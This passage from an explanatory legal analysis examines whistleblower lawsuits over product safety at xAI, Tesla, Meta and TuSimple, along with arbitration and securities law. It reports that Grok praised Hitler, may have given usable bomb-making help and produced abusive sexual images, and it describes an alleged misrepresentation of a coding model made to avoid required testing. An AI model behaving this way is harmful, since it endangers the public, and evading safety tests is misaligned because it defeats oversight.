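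Kim could have based his claim on a firmer rule. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate among customers by race, though it generally requires intent. An employer that screened job applicants with a biased chatbot could violate employment law. Either law could still help Kim if he had found that Grok treated people differently by race, and did not only describe racial groups differently, because unequal treatment is much closer to illegal discrimination than offensive description.

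Consumer protection may be his best category. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids sellers from claiming that a product has qualities it lacks. Kim says he believed xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. If his tests showed otherwise, xAI was already violating the act, and he did not have to predict future harm. But the complaint quotes no advertisement, and a slogan such as "truth-seeking" may be too vague to be false. The act protects people who buy or lease, which probably excludes Grok's free users. Kim also does not clearly say he told anyone that the marketing was misleading, rather than that the model was biased.

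California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is usually "unlawful" because it violates another law, so the ban on unlawful practices adds little if the other laws an engineer might cite don't apply. A practice can be "unfair" even if no other law forbids it, but the state's courts have used different tests for unfairness. An engineer who relies on unfairness alone comes close to reporting a policy he merely thinks unwise, and section 1102.5 does not protect such a report.

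Kim also says he thought xAI was violating internet regulations, but the complaint names none. In its clearest account of lawbreaking, the complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. This could help show Ba's attitude to testing, but section 1102.5 covers only federal, state and local law, and Kim does not say he reported the episode.

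### Warnings about future harm

Even if Kim has a suitable law to rely on, xAI can argue that the part of section 1102.5 he sued under does not cover future violations. That part protects information that "discloses a violation", while the neighbouring part protects employees who refuse to take part in activity that "would result in a violation". On this argument, legislators knew how to write about future violations and did so only for refusals.

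Kim can reply that a whistleblower is most useful before the harm occurs. The U.S. Department of Labor's review board took that view in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), ruling that the federal whistleblower law for public companies protects reports of violations that an employee reasonably believes are likely to happen. The decision does not bind a California court, and the "likely" standard is hard to meet for someone who warned that a chatbot might help build a bomb.

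His better reply is that Grok was already on the market, unlike the household robot that worried Figure's safety chief, so a failure rate measured in a test also estimates how often Grok was already failing in use. If Grok received 5,000 dangerous requests a month and gave usable help with 2 percent of them, about 100 requests would have succeeded each month. The statement "Grok could help someone build a bomb" would then understate what had probably already happened. For a claim under the explosives law, Kim would still need users who had revealed a violent plan. He would not need them for a consumer-protection claim, because everyone who paid for a supposedly unbiased chatbot would have received a biased one.

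xAI can say that Kim simply lost an argument about priorities. He wanted more staff, better tests and more refusals, and reasonable engineers disagree about all three. The company also published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, with test results that included how often the model answered harmful requests. If any warning that a general-purpose tool might help a criminal were a report of a crime, much ordinary product criticism would become protected activity.

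Kim's strongest response is the August report. It described how an existing product already behaved, and he sent it to the legal department, which suggests that he thought the problem was legal as well as technical. The department plainly had authority to investigate. xAI fired him within weeks, well within the 90-day period in section 98.6. His July warning also falls within that period, but his December and January warnings do not. If a judge dismissed the weapons claims as speculation, the case could still proceed on the discrimination report.

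A claim based on refusing an illegal order would avoid the timing problem. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim said xAI had pressured him to bypass safety features. His complaint mentions a "protected refusal to participate in violations", but does not describe any order he refused.

### "MechaHitler" and the later images

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim cites this as proof that he was right. The posts could not have influenced his warnings the previous winter, but he knew about them when he wrote the August report, and they gave him good reason to take bias in Grok seriously.

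The posts are weaker evidence for his legal claim. No American law prohibits a company's chatbot from praising Hitler, so the posts show that Grok was badly controlled but not that xAI broke any law.

The cause of the episode is also in dispute. xAI blamed bad code, while Kim blames clumsy instructions that the company gave Grok to counter a perceived bias. He says Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke". If Kim is right, a test of the model before the new instructions might have missed the problem. The episode would then support his demand for testing after every such change better than it supports his finding about the underlying model. His explanation also fits poorly with his portrayal of Musk as the executive who wanted bias testing done properly.

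The complaint's other example came after Kim's dismissal. In *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (January 2026), House Science Committee Democrats alleged that Grok had created thousands of images that amounted to revenge porn or child sexual abuse material. Those images cannot have shaped what Kim believed in September 2025, and he does not say he had warned about sexual images. His closest report was in December 2024, when he complained about resources for safety after xAI released an image generator. The images may suggest that xAI's safeguards were weak in general, but a judge could exclude them if they seem more likely to inflame the jury than to explain why Ba fired Kim.

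### Lost shares and SpaceX's liability

Kim asks for lost pay and benefits, compensation for distress, punitive damages and legal fees. He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, which would have made them his to keep. The complaint does not give the number of shares, their value or the vesting date.

The claim over the shares rests on the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. In *Guz v. Bechtel National*, the California Supreme Court said this duty does not give at-will employees a general right to keep their jobs, but it left room for a claim if an employer dismisses someone to cheat them of pay they have already earned. xAI will probably argue that unvested shares are not yet earned. The allegation also attributes a second motive to Ba, which does little harm to the section 1102.5 claim but could weaken the wrongful-discharge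 claim, which has a stricter test of causation.

SpaceX did not own xAI when Ba fired Kim, so it can hardly have been Kim's joint employer, the role Boeing allegedly had at Wisk. Kim alleges instead that SpaceX took on xAI's liabilities when it bought the company. If xAI survives as a separate subsidiary, SpaceX can argue that those liabilities stayed with xAI.

### The companies' response

Claims Journal reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment when Kim sued, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing. On October 16, 2026, the New York City Council questioned xAI, now called SpaceXAI, after issuing a subpoena. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations, according to BKReader. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters she believed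 this was a lie, Kang reported. A government-affairs manager may well not know about a dismissal from before SpaceX bought xAI, though the lawsuit had been in the news for four months. Whether or not her answer was true, it is not evidence of why Ba fired Kim.

SpaceX may try to move the case to arbitration. It has done so with another former employee, whose suit it first moved to federal court, according to *Joel Soileau v. Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2024). Moving Kim's suit to federal court would be harder, because all his claims arise under state law and, according to the complaint, both he and xAI are in California. A state judge can also order arbitration, but only if Kim agreed to it. Kim mentions no such agreement in the complaint and demands a jury. As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported a formal answer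 from either company, a request for arbitration or a ruling.

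## Tesla: a test-fleet lawsuit and an engineer's fight over arbitration

Javier Medrano managed the people who rode in Tesla's self-driving test cars in Houston, ready to take over when the software made a mistake. In a lawsuit that became public in late July 2026, he alleges that Tesla gave him far too many people to supervise and fired him for objecting. His complaint is mainly about how Tesla supervised its tests on public roads rather than the software.

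The case is in federal court in Houston, but it could be sent to arbitration. Courts have sent other Tesla employees' claims there, including those of Cristina Balan, an engineer who says the company forced her out in 2014 after she warned about a brake pedal.

### Thirty-eight operators and one manager

Medrano joined Tesla in 2023 and became the only operational manager of the Houston test fleet eight months later, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*. The cars ran Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software, with a safety operator on board. Tesla opened its driverless Robotaxi service in Houston in April 2026, almost a year after it fired Medrano, though some reports call the test cars robotaxis.

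Medrano had to check driving videos, ride along with operators every week, handle incidents and answer emergency calls, according to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026). His team grew from 15 operators to 38, who worked around the clock in eight-hour shifts. Riding with each of them for an hour a week would take 38 hours. The complaint describes a "dangerous 38:1 operator-to-manager ratio", well above a company baseline of 15 to one. Medrano attributes that baseline to Tesla's Autopilot director, Pete Scheutzow, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*.

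Some accounts also give 38 as the number of cars. Richman (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, describes 38 vehicles operating 24 hours a day. Staffing them in three shifts would take at least 114 operators, so the fleet on the road at any moment was probably much smaller. Thirty-eight operators could keep about nine cars running continuously if they each worked 40 hours a week, or about 14 if they each worked 60.

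Tesla might answer that the baseline applied to each shift. Thirty-eight operators over three shifts is about 13 per shift, which is within the limit. But that would require a separate manager for each shift, and Medrano says he covered all three alone while other test cities had several leads per shift. It would also help to know whether Tesla ever wrote the baseline down as a safety rule or whether Scheutzow only mentioned it as a target.

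The Next Web adds that the operators belonged to a "Rodeo Team" that let cars get into dangerous situations and intervened at the last possible moment, because this produced useful training data. Business Insider had reported the practice in 2024. If Houston's operators worked this way, they had less time to correct a mistake, and fatigue would have been a more serious problem.

### The crash call

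Medrano raised the staffing problem in February 2025. He told Scheutzow that the workload could leave him "not sleeping or eating correctly", and Scheutzow allegedly replied, "I don't get the impression you're drowning." Tesla then gave Medrano an ultimatum about his performance, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*. In March he emailed to ask for another team leader and a week or two off, calling the message "officially my S.O.S signal".

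At 2:05 a.m. on Sunday, March 30, a test car was in a collision. BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* reports that another vehicle sideswiped it, in which case the software may not have been at fault. Electrek reports that the test car hit a member of the public. The operator phoned Medrano, who says he "processed the phone call while physically asleep", laughed, and gave her unsafe guidance. She stayed at the scene for an hour, and an allegedly impaired stranger approached her.

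The next day Medrano told human resources that he had "no recollection" of the call. Someone there allegedly suggested that he set his phone to "Do Not Disturb". He later emailed the department about a "motor vehicle local safety oversight hazard on Houston public roads" and said the understaffing seemed contrary to Tesla's Code of Business Ethics. Tesla fired him on May 1. Scheutzow blamed him for not delegating, according to the complaint, and Medrano lost a stock award that was due to vest days later.

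Electrek reports that Tesla then promoted one of his subordinates into the job and brought in two more team leads from Dallas. This is good evidence that one manager was too few, and it makes the criticism about delegating look unfair. It is weaker evidence of retaliation, because Tesla could have understaffed the team, blamed him for the results and fixed the staffing after he left without his complaints playing any part.

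The crash call could badly hurt Medrano's case because he admits that he mishandled an emergency, which is a lawful reason to dismiss a safety manager. He can argue that he had warned Tesla days earlier that he was exhausted, so the company was punishing him for a failure he had predicted. CleanTechnica doubts his credibility, partly because he admits to taking a call in his sleep, but people seldom invent facts that damage their own case.

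Medrano wrote and filed the complaint without a lawyer. He wants his job back, lost pay and benefits, the value of the stock award, and compensation for distress. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment. BGR reported that the court had set a pretrial conference for November 19, 2026. As of December 5, the press did not appear to have reported the outcome of the conference, a formal answer from Tesla or any ruling.

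### The motor-vehicle whistleblower law

None of the main press accounts names the law Medrano is suing under, but he probably needs a federal one. A federal court can hear a case that arises under federal law, or one between citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. Tesla is incorporated and headquartered in Texas, so if Medrano is also a Texas citizen, only a federal claim would keep him in federal court. Texas law would not help him much anyway, since the *Sabine Pilot* rule protects only employees who refuse to commit a crime.

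The obvious candidate is 49 U.S.C. 30171, which Congress passed in 2012. It protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report a vehicle defect, a failure to meet a federal safety standard, or a violation of the rules on notifying owners and regulators. They may report to their employer or to the Department of Transportation. The law also protects employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, anything they reasonably believe violates federal vehicle-safety law.

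An employee must first complain to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within 180 days of the punishment. The U.S. Department of Labor lists a motor vehicle safety law among the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces. The causation test is the same as under California's section 1102.6. As with the consumer-product law, the employee can start again in federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 210 days.

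Medrano's 180 days to complain to OSHA ended on October 28, 2025. Even if he waited until that day, the 210 days ran out on May 26, 2026, two months before his lawsuit made the news. The dates fit a claim under this law, but only if he went to OSHA first, and press accounts mention no such complaint. If he filed none, Tesla could ask the judge to dismiss the claim without considering whether the fleet was safe.

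His reports also fit the law imperfectly, because a shortage of managers is not a defect in a car. The baseline of 15 to one and the Code of Business Ethics are Tesla's own rules, so breaking them does not by itself break federal law. Medrano could argue that unfinished driving software is safe on a public road only with proper human supervision, so supervision is part of the vehicle's safety. That argument makes sense as engineering, but a judge may think it stretches the word "defect".

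Medrano's case would be stronger if he had warned that the understaffing affected crash reports. Federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, and his job included handling incidents. Writing that nobody had time to investigate collisions properly would fit the statute much better than writing that he was exhausted.

### From a brake pedal to a defamation suit

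Cristina Balan worked on the early Model S, and her initials appear on its battery pack. Stumpf (2025), in *'Pure Evil': Tesla Whistleblower Will Get Day In Court With Elon Musk*, reports that she emailed Musk to warn that the car's floor mats could interfere with the brake pedal. The year before, Musk had told employees to take problems to anyone in the company, including him. Balan says that Tesla offered her a meeting with Musk, but that she found a lawyer there instead, who threatened to have members of her team deported if she did not resign. She left in 2014.

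Tesla says she resigned voluntarily, more than once. In a statement to the Huffington Post in 2017, it said she had worked on a "secret project" on company time, booked an unapproved trip and illegally recorded conversations. The company dismissed her complaints about a supplier and a fabric headliner as baseless. The statement, as Stumpf quotes it, does not mention the floor mats or the brakes.

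Stumpf also reports that Balan won a wrongful-termination case in 2017. In January 2019 she sued Tesla for defamation over the statement in a federal court in Washington State. Tesla replied that her employment contract required arbitration. The judge agreed in part, and in March 2021 the Ninth Circuit sent the whole claim to arbitration. Balan then added a claim against Musk over a remark he had allegedly made in August 2019.

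In November 2021 the arbitrator rejected all of Balan's claims as too late, without deciding whether Tesla had told the truth. The arbitrator had ruled that California law applied, which allows only one year to sue for defamation, and Balan had sued 16 months after Tesla's statement. Washington, where she sued, allows two years, so her claim against Tesla would have been in time under that state's law.

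### Why a zero-dollar award was a problem

An arbitrator's decision, called an award, does not have the force of a court judgment until a court confirms it. Tesla and Musk asked a federal court in California to confirm theirs, and the court did so in September 2022. On April 14, 2025, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out that confirmation in *Tesla Motors, Inc. v. Balan*, ruling that the lower court had lacked the power to hear the request (VanDyke, 2025).

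The Federal Arbitration Act sets out how courts should treat arbitration awards but does not give federal courts power over them. Because no federal law was at issue, Tesla had to show that more than $75,000 was at stake before a federal court could act on the award. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a judge asked to confirm or overturn an award may look only at the request itself, not at the dispute behind it. Balan's defamation claim might have been worth millions, but the award was for zero dollars, which did not meet the threshold.

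Oddly, the award fell short of the threshold because Tesla won completely; if the arbitrator had ordered Tesla to pay Balan $100,000, the award would have cleared it. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2025) questions how far the ruling reaches, since a company might be able to describe the original claims and their value in the request.

Tesla also argued that the case should be treated as if it had only been paused, which would have left it open when the award came. It relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that a judge who sends a case to arbitration must pause it, not dismiss it, if a party asks for a pause. But the Washington judge had dismissed Balan's suit at Tesla's request, and Tesla had not appealed. VanDyke held that it was too late to treat the case as paused.

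In May 2026, the Supreme Court gave employers a way to avoid this problem. It held unanimously in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* that a federal court that has paused a case for arbitration can later confirm or overturn the award (Sotomayor, 2026). The decision does not help Tesla against Balan because the court dismissed her case rather than pausing it.

The Ninth Circuit canceled only the confirmation of the award, and the 2021 decision sending Balan's claims to arbitration still stands. Stumpf wrote incorrectly that the court had thrown out the order to arbitrate and that Balan would get her day in court. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit tosses Tesla's win in engineer's defamation fight* (2025) said more cautiously that she "may get another chance". Her lawyer had argued that a state court was the right place to confirm the award, according to Courthouse News. California gives the winner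 of an arbitration four years to seek confirmation, so if California's rules apply, Tesla had until about November 2025. The loser has only 100 days to ask for an award to be overturned.

The April 2025 decision appears to be the latest reported ruling on the award as of December 5, 2026. Balan filed a separate defamation suit against Tesla in July 2022. *Tesla's Arbitration Win Upended In Ex-Exec's Defamation Case* (Eslinger, 2025) lists that suit but does not give its outcome.

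### What arbitration changes for a safety claim

Employers prefer arbitration mainly because it can be faster and cheaper than court, with fewer motions, less exchange of documents and no wait for a courtroom. Some employees benefit too, especially those who, like Medrano, have no lawyer and may struggle with federal procedure. The parties can also choose an arbitrator who has handled machinery disputes and might follow an argument about robot impact forces better than jurors would. California courts require an employer that imposes arbitration for claims like wrongful discharge to pay the costs that arbitration adds.

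Balan's case shows how arbitration can fail to save time. She asked for arbitration in August 2019 and got a decision based on deadlines 27 months later. The arbitrator paused the case for more than eight of those months while Tesla appealed over whether all of it belonged in arbitration. The fight over confirming the decision then took more than three years.

The greatest drawback of arbitration in safety disputes is usually secrecy. In court, test logs and engineers' testimony often become public unless a judge seals them. Arbitration hearings are closed, and the documents normally stay with the parties. If Gruendel had to arbitrate his case against Figure, he might obtain the company's full impact-test data and win, but workers at a factory using the same robot might never hear about either. Outsiders know the arbitrator's reasoning in Balan's case largely because Tesla took the award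 to court. An arbitration agreement cannot stop an employee from reporting a danger to a regulator, but the regulator would itself have to ask for the evidence.

An arbitrator also replaces the jury. Employers have good reason to avoid juries, which may sympathize more with a dismissed engineer and can award large sums. An arbitrator's decision also does not bind later cases. This is a drawback under a law like section 30171, because judges never get to decide whether poor supervision of a test car counts as a vehicle defect.

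A court can overturn an arbitration award only for limited reasons, such as corruption, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally not for an ordinary mistake of law. If Balan's arbitrator chose the wrong state's deadline, that alone would probably not have been enough. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected another former Tesla employee's challenge to an award in a race-discrimination case because the employee had not met the "high bar" for overturning it.

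### Which laws prevent it

Tesla still succeeds in enforcing these arbitration agreements. In February 2026, a federal judge sent a California factory worker's retaliation claims to arbitration despite his objection that the agreement was unenforceable, according to Law360's *Peloquin et al v. Tesla, Inc*. Whether a safety whistleblower can avoid arbitration depends heavily on the statute they sue under.

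| Law | Can an employer enforce an earlier agreement to arbitrate? |
|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, California | Usually yes |
| 49 U.S.C. 30171, motor vehicles | Probably; the law contains no ban |
| Section 219, consumer products | Probably; the law contains no ban |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701, defense contractors | Uncertain; employees cannot waive their rights, but the law does not mention arbitration |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies | No |
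| 2022 law on sexual harassment and assault | No, if the employee prefers court |

In 2010, Congress added the ban on forced arbitration to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report securities fraud. Federal whistleblower laws on consumer finance, tax and money laundering contain similar bans. An engineer who tells her employer that it is lying to investors about a test can therefore insist on going to court, while a colleague who reports that the same test endangers drivers may have to arbitrate.

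The defense statute may not keep employees like Miller, formerly of Shield AI, out of arbitration. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that a nearly identical law for civilian contractors does not forbid arbitration. That law forbids employees to waive their rights, but the court reasoned that arbitration changes only who decides the claim.

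An arbitration agreement does not bind the government if the government did not sign it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to sue an employer even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate. Nor does an arbitration agreement stop OSHA from investigating a complaint under section 30171. If Medrano complained to OSHA in time, the agency could still examine why Tesla fired him, even if the company persuades the judge in Houston to send his lawsuit to arbitration.

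## Meta and TuSimple: safety complaints brought under securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets employees avoid forced arbitration, but only if they report fraud or a breach of securities rules. A failed safety test is neither, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors but does not require a truck or a messaging app to be safe. A complaint about testing becomes a securities matter when the employee says the company's own tests revealed a risk and the company told investors something different, much as Figure's former safety chief said about the investor roadmap.

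A company can mislead investors without lying outright. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company over reports that presented a privacy failure as a possibility after Google had already found one. By the same reasoning, a warning that self-driving trucks "may behave unexpectedly" could mislead investors if one of the trucks had swerved across a highway the month before. But the risk must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. A defect that alarms an engineer may not meet that test at a trillion-dollar company because its financial effect is too small.

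### Section 806 and the question of intent

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron scandal. OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces section 806, the act's whistleblower provision. The section forbids retaliation by companies whose shares are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or that must file reports with it. It also applies to subsidiaries whose finances appear in such a company's consolidated accounts, and to their contractors.

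The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates an SEC rule, a federal law against defrauding shareholders, or one of four criminal laws on mail, wire, bank and securities fraud. Wire fraud may be the most useful of these for product testers, because a company that emails customers a false test result to get their money could be committing it. Courts disagree about whether such a fraud must also affect shareholders. The employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

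An employee has 180 days after being punished to complain to OSHA, and the case then follows the same steps as one under AIR21, the aviation statute. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can start over in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The section does not mention punitive damages.

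Section 806 also uses AIR21's contributing-factor test for causation, the same test California uses. Some courts had also required the employee to prove that the employer acted out of hostility to the report. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in February 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (Justia, 2024).

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor, who had just given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him from his post. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors to look for retaliatory intent.

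Justice Sotomayor's opinion restored the simpler test. Under it, a manager who likes an employee but removes him only because his reports cause trouble with another department has still punished him for reporting. Proof of hostility can help show that the report contributed to the removal, but it isn't required. UBS had warned that innocent employers would lose cases under this rule. Sotomayor answered that an innocent employer can show that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if he had reported nothing.

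In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect" the decision to fire him in any way. The majority required jurors to find that his report actually affected the decision. California's courts use nearly the same "tends to affect" wording for section 1102.5, so employees there may find the first step of a case slightly easier to prove than those who sue under federal law in New York.

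### The security exercise at WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig sued Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and four other executives under section 806 on September 8, 2025, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces much of the complaint. Baig lives in Texas, where state law gives private-sector whistleblowers very little protection. Shield AI's former product manager is likely to face the same problem.

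Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. That September he and Meta's central security team ran a red-team exercise, a test in which a company's staff play the attacker. He alleges the exercise showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy or steal it without leaving a trace. It should be easy to check Meta's records for who had access at the time. But if nobody logged access, neither Baig nor Meta can show whether any engineer misused it.

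According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he thought this violated a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had imposed, along with a $5 billion penalty, when the company was called Facebook. In August 2022 he told Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, that ten engineers worked on security, while companies of similar size had about 200. When Cathcart asked for details, Baig listed six failures in writing, including that WhatsApp had no full inventory of the data it held, did not monitor who looked at it, and let attackers take over about 100,000 accounts a day.

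One supervisor, Suren Verma, allegedly called the document "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned Baig that a vice president would fire him for it. Three days later, according to the complaint, another supervisor who had praised Baig in June told him he was performing badly. The complaint counts the three days from September 26, when Verma reviewed the document, but it also says Baig had shared it with executives on September 8. Counting from that date makes the gap three weeks, which would still suggest retaliation, though less strongly.

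In March 2023 Verma allegedly told Baig not to write that WhatsApp was violating the FTC order, because Baig wasn't a lawyer and the statement could surface in a lawsuit. Companies often prefer to leave legal conclusions to lawyers, but the remark would still help Baig prove that his managers knew he was reporting a violation of law. However, the order protected users' privacy and did not directly concern investors.

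The complaint's most quoted number, 500,000 hijacked accounts a day, is an extrapolation. Baig's team built a tool for recovering hijacked accounts and released it to 5 percent of users, who recovered about 25,000 accounts a day. Scaling that up to all users gives 500,000, which assumes that the 5 percent were typical and that every recovery followed a real hijacking. The true number would be lower if Meta had offered the tool first in countries with many hijackings, or if some people used it repeatedly. The rise from 100,000 a day in 2022 may also partly reflect a new way of counting. Baig says Meta withdrew the tool in December 2024.

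By then he had reported his concerns outside the company. He sent the SEC a tip on November 27, 2024, told Zuckerberg about it a week later, and complained to OSHA on January 17, 2025. On February 10 Meta notified him that it was dismissing him for poor performance, as part of a round of layoffs.

### Meta's answer and OSHA's letters

Meta denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp vice president, told CyberScoop (*Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, 2025) that Baig was spreading "distorted claims" after losing his job for poor performance. A colleague of Woog's said Baig had never been head of security. His formal title was software engineering manager, and other security specialists ranked above him.

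His rank does not affect whether section 806 covers him. It could affect how a jury judges his credibility and help Meta argue that he saw only part of the company's defences and drew the wrong conclusion.

Both sides can use Baig's performance record. He received a formal warning about his manner in November 2022, a letter about "serious collaboration issues" in May 2024 and his first rating below expectations that August. All of this came before he contacted the SEC, so Meta can say that it was already unhappy with him. But it also came after his September 2022 document, and Baig says the bad reviews were themselves punishment. He adds that Meta's personnel officer called the 2022 warning "generic and not actionable". A jury would have to decide whether Meta criticized him for how he treated colleagues or for raising security problems.

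OSHA sided with Meta. In a letter dated February 13, 2025, it wrote that Baig's reports "likely" did not meet the standard of reasonable belief, and that the concerns about his performance and behaviour broke the causal link between the reports and his treatment. A second letter, dated April 14, dismissed his complaint and told him he could appeal. A WhatsApp spokesman said the investigation had cleared the company of wrongdoing in the firing. That is doubtful, because only the February letter gives reasons, and Baig did not complain to OSHA about the firing until April 11. The February letter does show that OSHA found his earlier allegations weak, partly because of documents he had supplied.

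He could still sue after OSHA's dismissal because the Labor Department had not issued a final decision. His January complaint was 234 days old when he sued. His April complaint was only 150 days old, but the department had merged the two.

Baig could still complain about the 2022 warning, his oldest grievance, because he and Meta had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses a legal deadline. They signed it on May 6, 2023, a week before his time would have run out, and extended it nine times. It lapsed on January 15, 2025, and he filed two days later, still within the deadline. Few employees get such an agreement. Without one, an engineer who waits in the hope of repairing relations with her managers may miss the 180-day deadline.

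### Why the judge dismissed the case

On March 23, 2026, four days after a hearing, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler granted Meta's motion to dismiss Baig's suit. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the suit as concerning possible violations of the FTC order. That was the underlying problem with his case, because Section 806 does not list FTC orders among the violations it covers.

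His lawyers had tried several ways to connect the security failures to securities law. Beeler held that he had not adequately alleged that he reported a violation of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or facts that met the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She also found that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls, the checks that keep a company's books accurate, as Gina Kim (2026) reported in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*. A New York judge had ruled similarly in 2024, rejecting the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds was a failure of accounting controls.

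The Ninth Circuit does not require a whistleblower to prove fraud, but it said in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009) that a theory of shareholder fraud must at least approximate the basic elements of a fraud claim. Baig therefore needs to identify something Meta told investors, explain why his findings made it false or misleading, and show that he reported this. A complaint that Meta was breaking its promise to the FTC and could face huge fines would come close to meeting that standard. A complaint that Meta's annual report told investors it limits access to user data, when the exercise showed that it doesn't, would be much stronger.

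Baig's reports would probably have qualified for protection more easily under California's section 1102.5, which covers reports of violations of any federal or state law. The statute he chose gave him access to a jury and let him avoid arbitration, but it covers a much narrower range of reports.

Beeler dismissed the case without prejudice, which let the plaintiff file again. By late October 2026 he was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argues that the complaint repeats theories the court has already rejected and does not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports. The tolling agreement shows that someone at Meta knew from 2023 that he had a legal grievance, but only its lawyers may have known.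 As of December 5, 2026, the press had not reported a ruling on Meta's request.

### TuSimple's investors

Shareholders of TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, filed a lawsuit based on a safety complaint. The company went public in April 2021 and that December ran a truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody on board. On April 6, 2022, another of its trucks, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab, suddenly swerved left on a highway in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier.

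The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the truck had obeyed a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. According to an internal company report, the people in the cab had not restarted the system properly before engaging it. TuSimple called this human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disagreed, saying ordinary safeguards should have kept the truck from acting on such an old command. More than a dozen former employees told the newspaper that the company was taking risks with safety in its rush to put driverless trucks on the market.

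The shares fell by about 10 percent, and within weeks shareholders sued, alleging that TuSimple had overstated the safety of its technology. They had to connect a misleading statement to a loss on their shares, but unlike a dismissed engineer, they didn't have to show that anyone had made a protected report or been punished. Investors who sue over the documents for a company's initial public offering generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

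In 2024 TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million to settle the securities lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. By then the suit also alleged that executives had concealed dealings with Hydron, a truck company founded by one of TuSimple's co-founders. TuSimple's shares lost nearly half their value in a day in October 2022, when reports of federal investigations into those dealings emerged and the board fired the chief executive. Damages in such suits depend on falls in the share price, so the Hydron allegations may well account for more of the settlement than the crash does.

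| Case | Who sued | Money | What a court or jury decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Murray v. UBS* | A dismissed analyst | About $900,000 at trial, in a verdict later cancelled twice | A jury found retaliation; the verdict did not stand |
| *Baig v. Meta* | A dismissed security manager | None so far | His first complaint did not adequately allege a protected report |
| TuSimple | Shareholders | $189 million | Nothing about the truth of the allegations; the parties settled |

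The TuSimple settlement went to people who lost money on the company's shares. Former employees who had described the rushed testing had no claim to it unless they had also bought shares. The payment did not establish that anyone had lied about safety. The best-supported fact in the affair, that the truck followed an outdated command, came from the company's own report.

### What a stock-market listing changes for AI staff

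SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed their shares in 2026, so Section 806 now protects their employees. It also covers xAI's staff if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts, as a parent normally does with a company it controls.

Employees in Texas gain the most. Employees in California were already protected by section 1102.5, but they can now also refuse arbitration when they report a suspected securities violation. Devin Kim does not benefit, because xAI dismissed him in 2025, when it was still private.

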